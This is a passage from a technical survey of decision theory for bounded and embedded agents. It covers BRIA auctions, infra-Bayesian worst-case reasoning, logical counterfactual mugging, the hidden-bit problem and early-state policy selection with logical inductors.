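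Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by running an auction. Every hypothesis has an account, and each day it bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money and loses influence. Each account also receives a small daily allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i on day n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so it can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per day shrinks to zero, so in the long run the agent does not overestimate rewards on average.

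The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses do. It can't be as fast, at least when the agent keeps facing choices between different options and keeps estimating rewards below 1. If it were as fast, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would always reject this hypothesis without testing it.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent learns to take the $10 bill. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10 always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. After that, the agent's estimate is at least $10, and it has to take the $10 on nearly every day to avoid overestimating. A hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends, so it cannot discredit the $10 as a rich trader could with void bets.

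The general theorem concerns an option that pays at least some amount L whenever the agent takes it, where L can vary from day to day. If a fast program can identify the option and compute L, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least the average of L. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent learns to take the 0.5. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent learns to take one box, because the predictor also foresees the agent's tests.

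A second theorem covers options whose rewards are fixed by mathematics but too hard to predict. Suppose one option gives a reward equal to a distant binary digit of pi, and the other gives a known reward x. If no program within the relevant time limit can select digits whose average differs from 0.5, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will make a profit when the agent tests it. The same holds for promises between 0.49 and 0.5. So the agent learns to choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known reward when x is above 0.5, without using a market in mathematical sentences.

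Without promises, an agent that followed whichever rule had earned the most per test could choose the worse rule. Suppose the options are sums of money. One rule takes the largest sum, and another takes the smallest sum above $0.50 if there is one. If the agent happens to test the first rule mostly on days when no sum exceeds $0.50, the second will have the higher average. The first rule can promise exactly the largest sum on offer, which it always delivers, so an agent that compares rewards with promises isn't misled.

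The more usual standard for learners is low regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned. This standard reintroduces counterfactual payoffs and can favour bad choices. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a predictor who knows the probability p that the agent takes one box. Taking one box pays 0.25 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more. Always taking one box earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, since both boxes would have paid 1. Always taking both earns 0.25 with no regret. An agent that minimised regret would therefore choose the policy that earns the least.

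Two BRIAs that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair of BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1, and mutual cooperation gives each player 2.

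The proof relies on choosing when the agent tests each hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 3. The agent tests it only in rare rounds in which the other player also defects, so the agent earns 1 and the hypothesis's record falls by 2. In the remaining rounds both cooperate. The theorem shows only that such pairs of agents exist. It also covers pairs that defect against each other 99% of the time and cooperate otherwise, because each agent then gets slightly more than 1.

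**Counterfactual mugging.** A BRIA isn't updateless. Suppose it faces counterfactual mugging every day and always pays, which earns $45 a day on average. Consider a hypothesis that recommends refusing on heads, and promises $0 on heads and $100 on tails. Its promises would always come true, so the agent could reject it on only finitely many days, and the agent's estimates would average at least $50. That exceeds the $45 it earns, which violates the first condition. If the agent instead chose between the two policies before each flip, it would learn to pay, so its behavior depends on how the problem divides up its choices.

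### Choosing by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) introduced in 2020, keeps the branches of a decision together. Kosoy wanted to address a problem for Bayesian learners, whose usual guarantees hold only if one of their hypotheses is true. She explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, which makes it too complex for any one of them to describe fully.

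An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to its members. One hypothesis might specify that every second bit of a sequence comes from a fair coin and leave the other bits unconstrained. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected value over the set and picks the policy with the highest score. If the world behaves like some member of the set, the agent can expect at least that score.

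Predictors require a further device, known as the Nirvana trick. The set contains a member for each prediction the predictor might have made, whether or not it matches the agent's policy. Any outcome in which the agent's action proves the prediction wrong then counts as infinitely good. A worst-case agent never counts on such luck, so it effectively scores each policy alongside a correct prediction. In counterfactual mugging, with $10 at stake on heads and $100 on tails, the scores are:

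| Policy on heads | If Omega predicted "pays" | If Omega predicted "refuses" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 | infinite | $45 |
| Refuse | infinite | $0 | $0 |

The agent plans to pay. Ordinary conditioning would undo the plan once the coin landed heads, by deleting the branch with the $100. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps that branch's value as a running total. Each member of the set is a pair (m, b), where m gives weights to the outcomes that are still possible and b is the value from branches that observation has ruled out. In the form that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use, observing an event L changes the pair like this:

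```
(m, b)  →  (m restricted to L,   b + the expected value, under m, of outcomes outside L)
```

After heads, the member in which Omega predicted "pays" has a weight of 0.5 on the heads branch, and its b is 0.5 × $100 = $50. Paying still scores 0.5 × (−$10) + $50 = $45. In the other member b is 0, so refusing still scores $0, and the agent pays. (The full rule also rescales the numbers, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The agent updates on the coin but still behaves as an updateless agent would. To do so, it has to know how much it values outcomes it can no longer reach.

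A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* suspected that the Nirvana trick amounted to evidential decision theory. The two agree in Newcomb's problem but differ in counterfactual mugging, where an evidential agent that has seen the coin refuses to pay Omega.

The trick fails when the agent has no chance of proving a wrong prediction wrong. Take Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, who fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the small box on seeing both full. In one member of the set, she expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the large one empty. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 would prove her wrong if it saw the large box full, but here the large box is always empty. The agent therefore never gets the infinite reward, and its worst case is the $1,000 in the small box. An agent that always takes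 both boxes has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer the policy that would really have earned it $1,000,000.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls the condition that rules out such problems pseudocausality. Roughly, what the agent would do in a situation must make no difference if that situation has no chance of arising. Counterfactual mugging satisfies this condition because the coin lands heads half the time whatever Omega predicts. The transparent boxes satisfy it if the predictor occasionally fills the large box by mistake, which is one of the variants in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. Kosoy told AXRP that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes". This is true of most of the standard list, but the theory solves the transparent boxes only if the predictor sometimes makes that mistake.

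Aryal and colleagues built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In one experiment, two levers give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better lever also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to whether its world is risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, median regret was about 610 for a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe, and 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

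The agent also took one box in a Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10 whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that scores whole policies would have done the same. Their program handles only single-step problems so far.

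### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps ordinary Bayesian averaging but enlarges the hypotheses to include the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and perceptions, and the agent updates on both. It then follows an embedded best response, which is the policy with the highest expected reward when the agent predicts each perception from P(perception | history, action). Because the agent's action is evidence about which universe it is in, the action can also be evidence about other agents.

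Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns 80% probability to universes where the other player is its copy, split equally between both cooperating and both defecting. It divides the other 20% equally among the four combinations of moves. Given that the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.45/0.5 = 90%. Cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so the agent cooperates. An agent that updated only on perceptions would assign a 50% probability to the other player cooperating, whichever move it made itself. It would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and so defect.

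The conditional probabilities are defined only if the agent assigns positive probability to every action after every history, a requirement called a grain of uncertainty. The requirement restricts the agent's beliefs but doesn't force it to explore.

A second requirement, the grain of truth, is that the agent gives positive probability to the universe it is in. This is hard to arrange because the true universe contains the agent, whose choices depend on its list of hypotheses. Adding the true universe to the list may change what the agent does, which would make a different universe the true one. The paper proves that some classes of universes avoid this problem and include every computable universe. One construction gives programs access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that use the same device.

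With a grain of truth, the agent's predictions become accurate, including those about itself. But the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent could start out assigning most of its probability to universes where it takes the $5 and gets $5, or takes the $10 and gets nothing. It would take the $5 every day, predict this perfectly, and never learn what the $10 pays. The paper therefore proves only that such agents approach a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each responds well to its own beliefs. It needs extra conditions to show that those beliefs are right about untaken actions.

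These agents are not updateless either. Like other evidential agents, they refuse to pay Omega once the coin has landed heads, and they pay in XOR blackmail. The paper leaves out functional decision theory and a version of evidential decision theory that conditions on whole policies, on the grounds that both are hard to formalise for an agent that acts step by step.

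## Whether to be updateless about mathematical facts

An infra-Bayesian agent pays Omega even after seeing the coin land heads. Suppose Omega uses a logical coin instead, such as the parity of the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, Omega gives $100 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even. The agent cannot compute the digit when it first hears of the game, but it can by the time Omega asks. Once it finds the digit is even, it knows the branch with the $100 was never possible. To pay anyway, it needs logical updatelessness, meaning it must be updateless about the results of computation as well as about observations.

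### Arguments for and against paying

Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues for paying by imagining an AI that has to write a program to play in its place. The AI cannot compute the digit but the program will be able to, and the AI keeps whatever the program earns. Writing a program that pays when Omega asks amounts to a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. At even odds the bet is worth $45, so the AI takes it. If the AI would refuse to pay when playing for itself, it has a reason to replace itself with something that pays. It avoids this only if it would pay after computing the digit, even if the answer is by then as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

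Slepnev finds this startling, since the AI loses real money to help a copy of itself in a world where arithmetic is different. Commenters disagreed about whether mathematical uncertainty deserves special treatment. One imagined a safe that holds an ordinary fact and opens only for someone who can solve a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact then feels just like not knowing the solution, which suggests treating both kinds of ignorance alike. Another replied that UDT uses observations only to locate the agent within a fixed collection of possible worlds, whereas a calculation can reveal that some of those worlds do not exist, and so change the value of every policy. This commenter leaned towards refusing.

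The argument from commitment also depends on when the agent could have committed. An AI that already knew the digit was even would write a program that refuses. The same is true of a physical coin, but there it is fairly clear what the agent should have believed before the flip. It is much less clear what an agent should believe about a digit of pi before doing any calculation.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) presents a variant in which paying looks worse. Omega comes back every week, forever, and uses the same digit each time. The prior still gives the digit a 50% chance of being odd, so an updateless agent pays every week. If the digit turns out to be even, the agent never collects anything, whereas with a fresh digit each week it would collect $100 about half the time and average $45 a week.

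Demski considers a rule under which the agent judges its policies by its beliefs at an earlier time, which moves forward without limit. The agent then eventually updates on every fact and stops paying. He does not fully endorse the rule, and he raises the objection that an agent that expects to update has a reason to make itself more updateless.

### What Omega has to work out

The game relies on a logical counterfactual. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would have done had it been even. Omega can't find this out just by running the agent, because the agent computes the digit and finds that it is odd. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), which introduced the logical version of the problem, has Omega edit the agent's code first. Omega finds the step that tests whether the digit is even, replaces it with the answer "yes", and runs the result.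 An agent that hands over the money only if the digit is odd would refuse whenever Omega really asked. If Omega ran this agent unedited, it would pay, but the edited version refuses, so Omega rightly keeps the $100.

A commenter objected that the answer depends on how Omega chooses to edit, since the test might be buried in obscure code or the agent might check the digit in several ways. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed comparing proofs instead. Omega would assume that the agent pays if "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". But if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, both statements have short proofs, because a contradiction implies anything, and the comparison may have nothing to do with the agent.

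Some versions of the game avoid impossible worlds. In one, Omega picks the position of the digit at random. The random position replaces the coin, and some actual positions have even digits and others have odd ones. This also removes the worry that Omega might make money by choosing digits it already knows to be even.

Another commenter noticed that Nesov's editing gives the agent an ordinary reason to pay. An agent that finds the digit even cannot tell whether it is even or whether Omega has edited the agent's code to make it seem so. In the second case the digit is odd and paying earns the $100. This reasoning works only if Omega runs an edited copy of the agent, and there may be no such copy if Omega reasons about the code abstractly, as the predictor does in Agent Simulates Predictor.

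### Updating on computations but not on observations

A natural compromise is to stay updateless about observations but update on every calculation. A participant in the discussion of Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* defends this compromise, arguing that it never discourages clear thinking and still allows cooperation in the Newcomb-like problems common in the real world. Logical counterfactual mugging seems rare, and an agent that expects such a problem could bind itself in advance, for example by building another agent. The participant accepts that the compromise gives up some value.

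The claim about clear thinking is doubtful. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that updates on its own calculation would have been better off not thinking. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky argues more generally that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information as its past self would have wanted.

Soto agrees, but replies that the past self still has to choose which information its later actions should depend on. Depending on more information helps the agent respond well in some situations but lets other agents exploit it in other situations. No rule settles this choice independently of the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will choose differently. Committing in advance has the same difficulty, because the agent must choose the commitment before it has thought much about anything.

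Soto also doubts that there is a sharp line between observing and computing, a doubt he traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. The defender of the compromise replies that the line can be drawn at the agent's boundary, with whatever arrives through its sensors counting as observation and whatever it works out internally as computation. That line is clear enough, but it has odd results. An agent would pay Omega if it read the millionth digit off a calculator's screen but refuse if it did the same calculation internally.

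### The hidden bit

Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows more clearly what an agent loses by updating on everything it has worked out. Each day the agent again chooses between $5 and $10. It also knows a bit, 0 or 1, that a far more powerful predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The two values are equally likely, so the policies compare like this:

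| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $10 whatever the bit | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 whatever the bit | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 if the bit is 0 and the $10 if it is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that uses logical inductor decision theory ends up taking the $10 whether the bit is 0 or 1, which is the worst of these policies. When the bit is 1, nothing it does now affects what it would have done with a 0, and when the bit is 0, no reward is at stake. If it didn't know the bit, it would learn to take the $5 and average $55 a day, so knowing the bit costs it $45 a day.

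Garrabrant sets up the problem to exclude the difficulties that logical inductors have with exploration and untaken actions. The agent and the predictor each have an inductor. The agent's deductive process supplies each random bit in time for that day's choice, while the predictor's supplies it much later. The predictor can foresee when the agent will explore, and Garrabrant stipulates that it also knows what the agent would do if given a false bit.

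This case for logical updatelessness is stronger than the one based on a single digit of pi, because the agent does not have to care about impossible worlds. About half of the bits are 1, and on those days an agent with the best policy really collects the reward. An agent that hasn't yet learned the day's bit, but knows that it will take the $10 whatever it learns, would want to commit to taking the $5, so it has a reason to replace its own decision theory.

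Garrabrant thinks the pattern is common. Someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though this hurts them somewhat socially, so that a refusal would reveal nothing if they did have one. Poker players face the same problem, since a player who bets only with strong cards shows the others what she holds.

A Bayesian agent could solve the problem with UDT by going back to its prior, in which the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and choosing a policy for both values. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its price changes are not Bayesian updates.

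### The missing prior

A logical inductor's first prices are a poor substitute because they can be almost anything. If the first price of "the millionth digit is even" happened to be $0.99, an agent using it would refuse to pay Omega, no matter how long it thought afterwards. Despite this problem, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses a cruder method and lets an inductor choose the policy after running only briefly.

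Researchers had tried to construct a prior over mathematical statements before logical induction. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a scheme that scores whole theories, including inconsistent ones. A theory's quality is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint, and a statement's quality is that of the best theory containing it. The scheme can fail when Omega needs to know what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different. A theory with the wrong digit must violate some constraint, but the score doesn't ensure that the violation is in the calculation of pi rather than in the agent's own program.

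Garrabrant later tried universal inductors. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s, in which each bit can stand for the truth or falsehood of a sentence. These probabilities form a proper distribution every day, and the inductor receives no theorems as input. To reason about arithmetic, the agent conditions the distribution on the PA theorems proved so far. It can therefore return to a state in which it has learned no theorems by dropping the condition. Garrabrant's agent used this unconditioned distribution to choose a policy, which assigned an action to each set of theorems its deductive process might produce.

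The attempt failed because a universal inductor favours simple patterns. A short program can print the digits of pi. A string that matches pi for a million places and then departs from it takes longer to describe, so it gets a much lower probability. A well-developed universal inductor therefore predicts the digits correctly even with no information about PA, and dropping the theorems does not make it uncertain whether a digit is even. The inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, but logical updatelessness requires uncertainty about the results of calculations.

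In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski asked whether a solution to the problem of untaken actions would also provide updatelessness. He assumed that the agent had a trusted formal system that could prove how much it would have earned with another strategy, and used this to construct a plausible substitute for updatelessness. The construction assumes logical counterfactuals, which nobody knows how to supply.

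Soto and Demski returned to the problem in 2023, adding rationality conditions to logical induction until they could define a version of UDT. Demski and colleagues later judged it "not a very good one", and it did not lead to a proof that such agents would not modify their own decision procedure.

### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues suggest that a bad prior need not do much harm if the agent acts as though it had updated whenever that benefits it. They illustrate this with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every possible bias equally likely. Omega shows the agent several sample flips, then flips the coin once more. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega may give the agent $100. Whether the agent should pay depends on how Omega decides whether to give the $100.

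In one version, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same sample flips. If h is the probability of heads given the samples, the expected value of paying is h × (−$10) + (1 − h) × $100, which is positive when h is below 10/11. After nine heads out of nine, the probability of another is 10/11, so the agent is indifferent. After ten out of ten, it is 11/12, so the agent refuses.

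In the other version, Omega adds up the probability that the agent would pay over all the samples the agent might have seen, and gives the $100 with that total probability. The agent then pays whatever the samples are, even after ten heads, because being willing to pay in that case also raises its chance of getting the $100 when other samples come up. It treats the final flip as fair because the possible biases average out to a fair coin. So an updateless agent uses the evidence from its samples if and only if Omega uses that evidence in its prediction.

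The general principle comes from splitting an expectation into branches. Let φ be the statement that the agent takes a certain action in a certain situation, and let o range over the observations it might make:

```
E[ u | φ ]  =  the sum, over all o, of  p(o | φ) × E[ u | φ, o ]
```

If φ has almost no effect on how likely each observation is or on how well the agent does in the other branches, only the agent's own branch matters to its choice, so it acts as if it had updated. It acts differently only when its prior implies that an action in one branch affects another.

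But a bad prior can contain bad reasons to update. In one of Demski's examples, the prior gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who reward agents for having updateful policies. If the reward is more than the $45 that paying Omega is worth on Earth, an updateless agent refuses to pay, even if it has long known that it lives on Earth. A prior broad enough to let an agent learn about many kinds of world will include many such possibilities.

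Demski has explored the idea that the hypotheses in a prior should bargain with one another instead of having fixed weights. A hypothesis that demands too much from the others, as the lizard world does, might then have less influence. He leaves the details open. Bargaining also would not explain why the agent pays in a single counterfactual mugging, since the branch that loses $10 gets nothing in return.

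### Belief states as observations

Applying the principle to computations also requires specifying what the agent observes when it computes. Demski and colleagues count the logical inductor's entire list of prices as the observation, because a list of proved sentences would leave out what the inductor has partially inferred from them. A policy then assigns an action to every price list the agent might observe.

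To evaluate such a policy in advance, the agent needs a probability for each future price list. But on any given day, an inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states a whole price list is far longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat proposed Bayesian logical induction to address this problem, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe.

Eisenstat starts with a logical inductor Q whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability every day, so that the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, for example. "Small" sentences are those that Q really prices on a given day, and all others are "large". The logical induction criterion leaves the prices of large sentences free, so Eisenstat sets them to describe how Q's prices might change. The new inductor P has to satisfy these rules, in which L and M are possible price lists and L(φ) is the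 price of φ on list L:

```
1.  P_n(φ) = Q_n(φ), rounded                   if φ is small on day n
2.  P_n(φ | Q_m = L) = L(φ)                    if day m is later than n
3.  P_n(φ | Q_m = L and Q_k = M) = L(φ)        if day m is later than k
4.  P_n(φ) = the sum, over all L, of  P_n(Q_n+1 = L) × L(φ)
```

Rounding keeps the number of possible lists finite. By rules 2 and 3, P defers to Q's later prices, and to the latest of them if given several. Rule 4 makes today's price the average of tomorrow's possible prices. If "the millionth digit is even" costs $0.50 today and will cost either $0.90 or $0.40 tomorrow, P must give the higher price a probability of 20%, because 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.50.

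When tomorrow's list arrives, P's new prices equal its old prices conditioned on that list, which is an ordinary Bayesian update. The agent can therefore return to an earlier day's beliefs and treat everything learned since as observation. P differs from Q on small sentences only by rounding, so it remains a logical inductor as long as the rounding errors shrink fast enough.

The rules are easy to satisfy in a useless way, by making P certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Rule 4 then holds automatically, but P gives probability zero to every price change that actually happens. An updateless agent with these beliefs would give no weight to the price lists it might have after computing the digit, so it would have no basis for choosing what to do in either case. The certainty also conflicts with P's small beliefs, since a logical inductor learns that its prices keep changing.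 Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete.

UDT needs more than sensible probabilities for future price lists. The agent must also estimate what follows from "with price list L, I take action a", which is a large sentence too. Soto proposed that an agent confident in a general claim should be as confident in each of its instances, including the large ones, so that what it knows about the consequences of its actions carries over to them. Demski and colleagues add that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B.

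They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent with limited computation, and would support a theorem that such an agent would not want to modify itself. They have proved neither claim, and their existing theorems about self-modification assume an ordinary probability distribution. They also have no condition that makes the agent act as if it had updated on a computation whenever that would benefit it.

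Demski has since given lower priority to combining UDT with learning, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He now works on agents that do update, studying when one logical inductor should trust another.

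## Choosing a policy from an early state of belief

Demski's 2017 method, early-state policy selection, needs no probabilities for future price lists. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly, uses those early prices to pick a policy, and then runs the inductor for much longer to give the policy good information to act on. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", but it seems to handle most of the standard problems that call for logical updatelessness.

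### The algorithm

The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, and n is the number of the current one. It has time to run the market to day n, but it first stops at a much earlier day f(n), where f is a slowly growing function such as the logarithm. Let S_n be a finite list of candidate programs, each of which reads the market's prices and returns an action. Then:

```
m       =  f(n)
best    =  the program p in S_n that maximises
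           E_m[ U_x | f(x) = m, and the policy for problem x is p ]
policy  =  a random program from S_n on exploration rounds;  otherwise best
action  =  what policy returns when it reads the prices of day n
```

U_x is the payoff from problem x. The formula uses x instead of n because the early market may not yet trade in sentences that mention a number as large as n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, then every problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575 has day 19 as its early stage. The market on day 19 estimates how well a program would do on an unspecified problem in that range. The selected program can read the actual n and respond to it.

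Most of the useful candidates are simple because they can use the prices of day n, which already reflect most of the reasoning needed. One candidate takes whichever action has the highest conditional expected utility on day n, as in logical inductor decision theory. If the early market's prices give this candidate the highest expected utility, the agent selects it and then uses the later market's prices to choose an action.

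The list of candidate programs must grow, because otherwise it might never include the best one, but it must grow slowly. Suppose a thousand programs are each worth $10, and the market's estimates are off by up to $3. The agent picks the program with the highest estimate, which is probably close to $13, but gets only $10. The estimate for each program improves with time, but if new programs are added too quickly, the agent will keep choosing overrated ones. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can correct this by betting that all the programs near the top are overrated. Demski expects that some rate of growth gives the trader enough time, but he did not work out the rate.

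Exploration keeps traders from discrediting a good program with void bets. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) explains that the exploration probabilities must have an infinite sum. If the agent explores with probability 2^(−n) on day n, the sum is only 1, and a rich enough trader can afford to bet against a good strategy forever. Probabilities of 1/n also shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so the trader would keep losing money.

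The agent explores whole programs instead of single actions, an idea from Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017). The early market's prices trigger exploration through the same kind of self-referential sentence that logical inductor agents use. The early market therefore cannot predict in which rounds the agent will explore, but anyone able to run the market well past day m can.

This helps in the problem from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* where the agent gets a bonus of up to $100 if the market predicts that it will take the $5. A logical inductor agent missed the bonus because the market could not predict its exploration. The market can predict the exploration if the bonus depends on the prices of day n and the exploration depends on the prices of day m. The agent then earns about $105 when it explores a program that takes the $5 and about $10 when it explores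 one that takes the $10, so it learns to take the $5.

### How it does on the standard problems

Demski gives short arguments for what the agent converges to as n grows, without full proofs. Most of them also require a suitable f.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent learns to take the $10, because it sometimes explores programs that take it.

In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, the agent pays if the market cannot compute the digit by day f(n), because on that day paying still has the higher expected value. By day n the agent may know that the digit is even, but the program it has chosen pays anyway.

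In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, the agent can run the market to day n, while the predictor can run it only to some earlier day g(n). If f(n) is much smaller than g(n), the predictor has time to repeat the calculation that selected the agent's policy, so its prediction depends on that policy. The early market can learn that programs that take one box find the million dollars in it. By day n the agent can see the prediction, but its policy doesn't use this information to take the extra $1,000.

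The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its beliefs to decide how much money to put in the box. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95% of the time. At 96%, the agent averages $1,000,040. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent does best by always taking one box.

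A proof-based agent can't easily get the same result by stopping its search early. In an example from a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, the predictor reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The agent would like to reason that if it stops now and takes one box, the predictor can prove that it does, but if it keeps thinking, the predictor can't and the agent will get only the small prize. It would have to stop early enough to prove that the predictor can still foresee its choice, but late enough to check that the predictor won't prove anything false in the time it has. The bounded form of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any stopping point meets both requirements. A suitable stopping point probably exists for a logical inductor, because it can learn to trust a stronger system's predictions without proving them sound.

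Demski models the letter in XOR blackmail by adding it to the list of proved sentences that the agent's market receives. Whether or not it will really send a letter, the predictor simulates an agent that has received one and observes whether that agent pays. The agent uses the early market to choose a policy before any letter arrives, when refusing has the lower expected loss, so it learns to refuse.

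A creator wants an agent that will plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function. She reads its code and runs it only if she predicts that it will plant them. Suppose that existing is worth 10 to the agent and planting lowers its utility by 1. If it chooses a policy before it knows whether it exists, planting is worth 9 and not planting is worth 0, so it plants. Once it knows that it exists, planting seems only to lower its utility by 1.

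This last result depends on the problem's setup. If the payoffs include what happens in worlds where the creator never runs the agent, a slow enough f solves the problem in the same way that it solves Agent Simulates Predictor. But it would be natural to start the agent's market with some axioms about the agent itself or its sensory data. The early market could then infer that the agent exists before choosing a policy, and the agent would not plant the flowers.

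### Why Troll Bridge still defeats it

In Troll Bridge, where the troll punishes the agent for crossing as exploration, Demski expects the agent to eventually stop crossing except when it explores. His sketch of the proof, mainly due to Eisenstat, uses the Löbian argument for logical inductors described earlier, but replaces the later prices with the early market's prices.

A slower f only delays the early market's discovery of this proof, because any f that grows without limit eventually reaches a day when the market has found it. The argument about the bridge covers all sufficiently large n at once, whereas the digits can get harder as n grows, so the early market can remain ignorant of every new one. An f that stopped growing might avoid the proof, but then the beliefs behind the agent's choice of policy would stop improving too.

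Demski says he did not check the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment. Christiano suggested examining a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial money wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that this trader loses its influence immediately if prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, but he conceded that a market that responds to proofs more gradually might block the argument. The market with capped trades, described earlier, uses this possibility.

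### How early to choose

The other results depend on choosing the policy on a day when prices are already sensible but do not yet reflect whatever the agent should ignore, and the theory gives no way to identify such a day.

Take a counterfactual mugging in which the digit for problem n needs about √n days of market time to compute. Suppose also that the market's prices are little better than noise before day 100. In problem 1,000,000, the digit is even and takes 1,000 days to compute. Three choices of f then compare like this:

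| f(n) | Early stage | Early beliefs about the digit | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | day 19 | noise | pays or refuses, depending on the noise |
| cube root of n | day 100 | 50% likely to be even | pays |
| n − 1,000 | day 999,000 | certainly even | refuses |

With the slow f in the first row, the early market might happen to give a 95% probability to the digit being even. Paying would then be worth 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50, so the agent would refuse. With the fast f in the last row, the agent has good beliefs, but they include whether the digit is even, which it should have ignored.

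The logarithm eventually works, but it doesn't reach day 100 until problem 2^100, or about 10^30. At that point, it works for digits that are much easier to compute than the cube root allows. If the digit in that problem took only 10,000 days to compute, an agent using the logarithm would still choose its policy on day 100, while one using the cube root would wait until about day 10 billion and refuse to pay.

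Demski considers this a real trade-off, not just a defect of the method. An agent that pays over easy mathematical facts has to choose its policy while it still takes seriously the possibility that they are false, and at that stage it will also take wilder possibilities seriously. He criticizes the method for giving no guidance on where to stop.

Commenters on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposed several ways around this. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings and similar problems at the very beginning, and deciding what to do as soon as one turns up. Demski answered that the market's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested using a still earlier market, at day f(f(n)), to decide how to use the market at day f(n). Soto replied that this gives more protection against learning the wrong thing too soon, but relies on an even sillier market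 and leaves open how fast f should grow.

Soto argues that the problem has no general solution, because reducing the risk of having learned too much increases the risk of having learned too little. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he describes a case where this trade-off would be easy to avoid. If an agent knew that it would need the trillionth digit of pi only for a television quiz, it could compute the digit there, answer and forget it. But an agent usually doesn't know in advance which facts it will need in which situations. It also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

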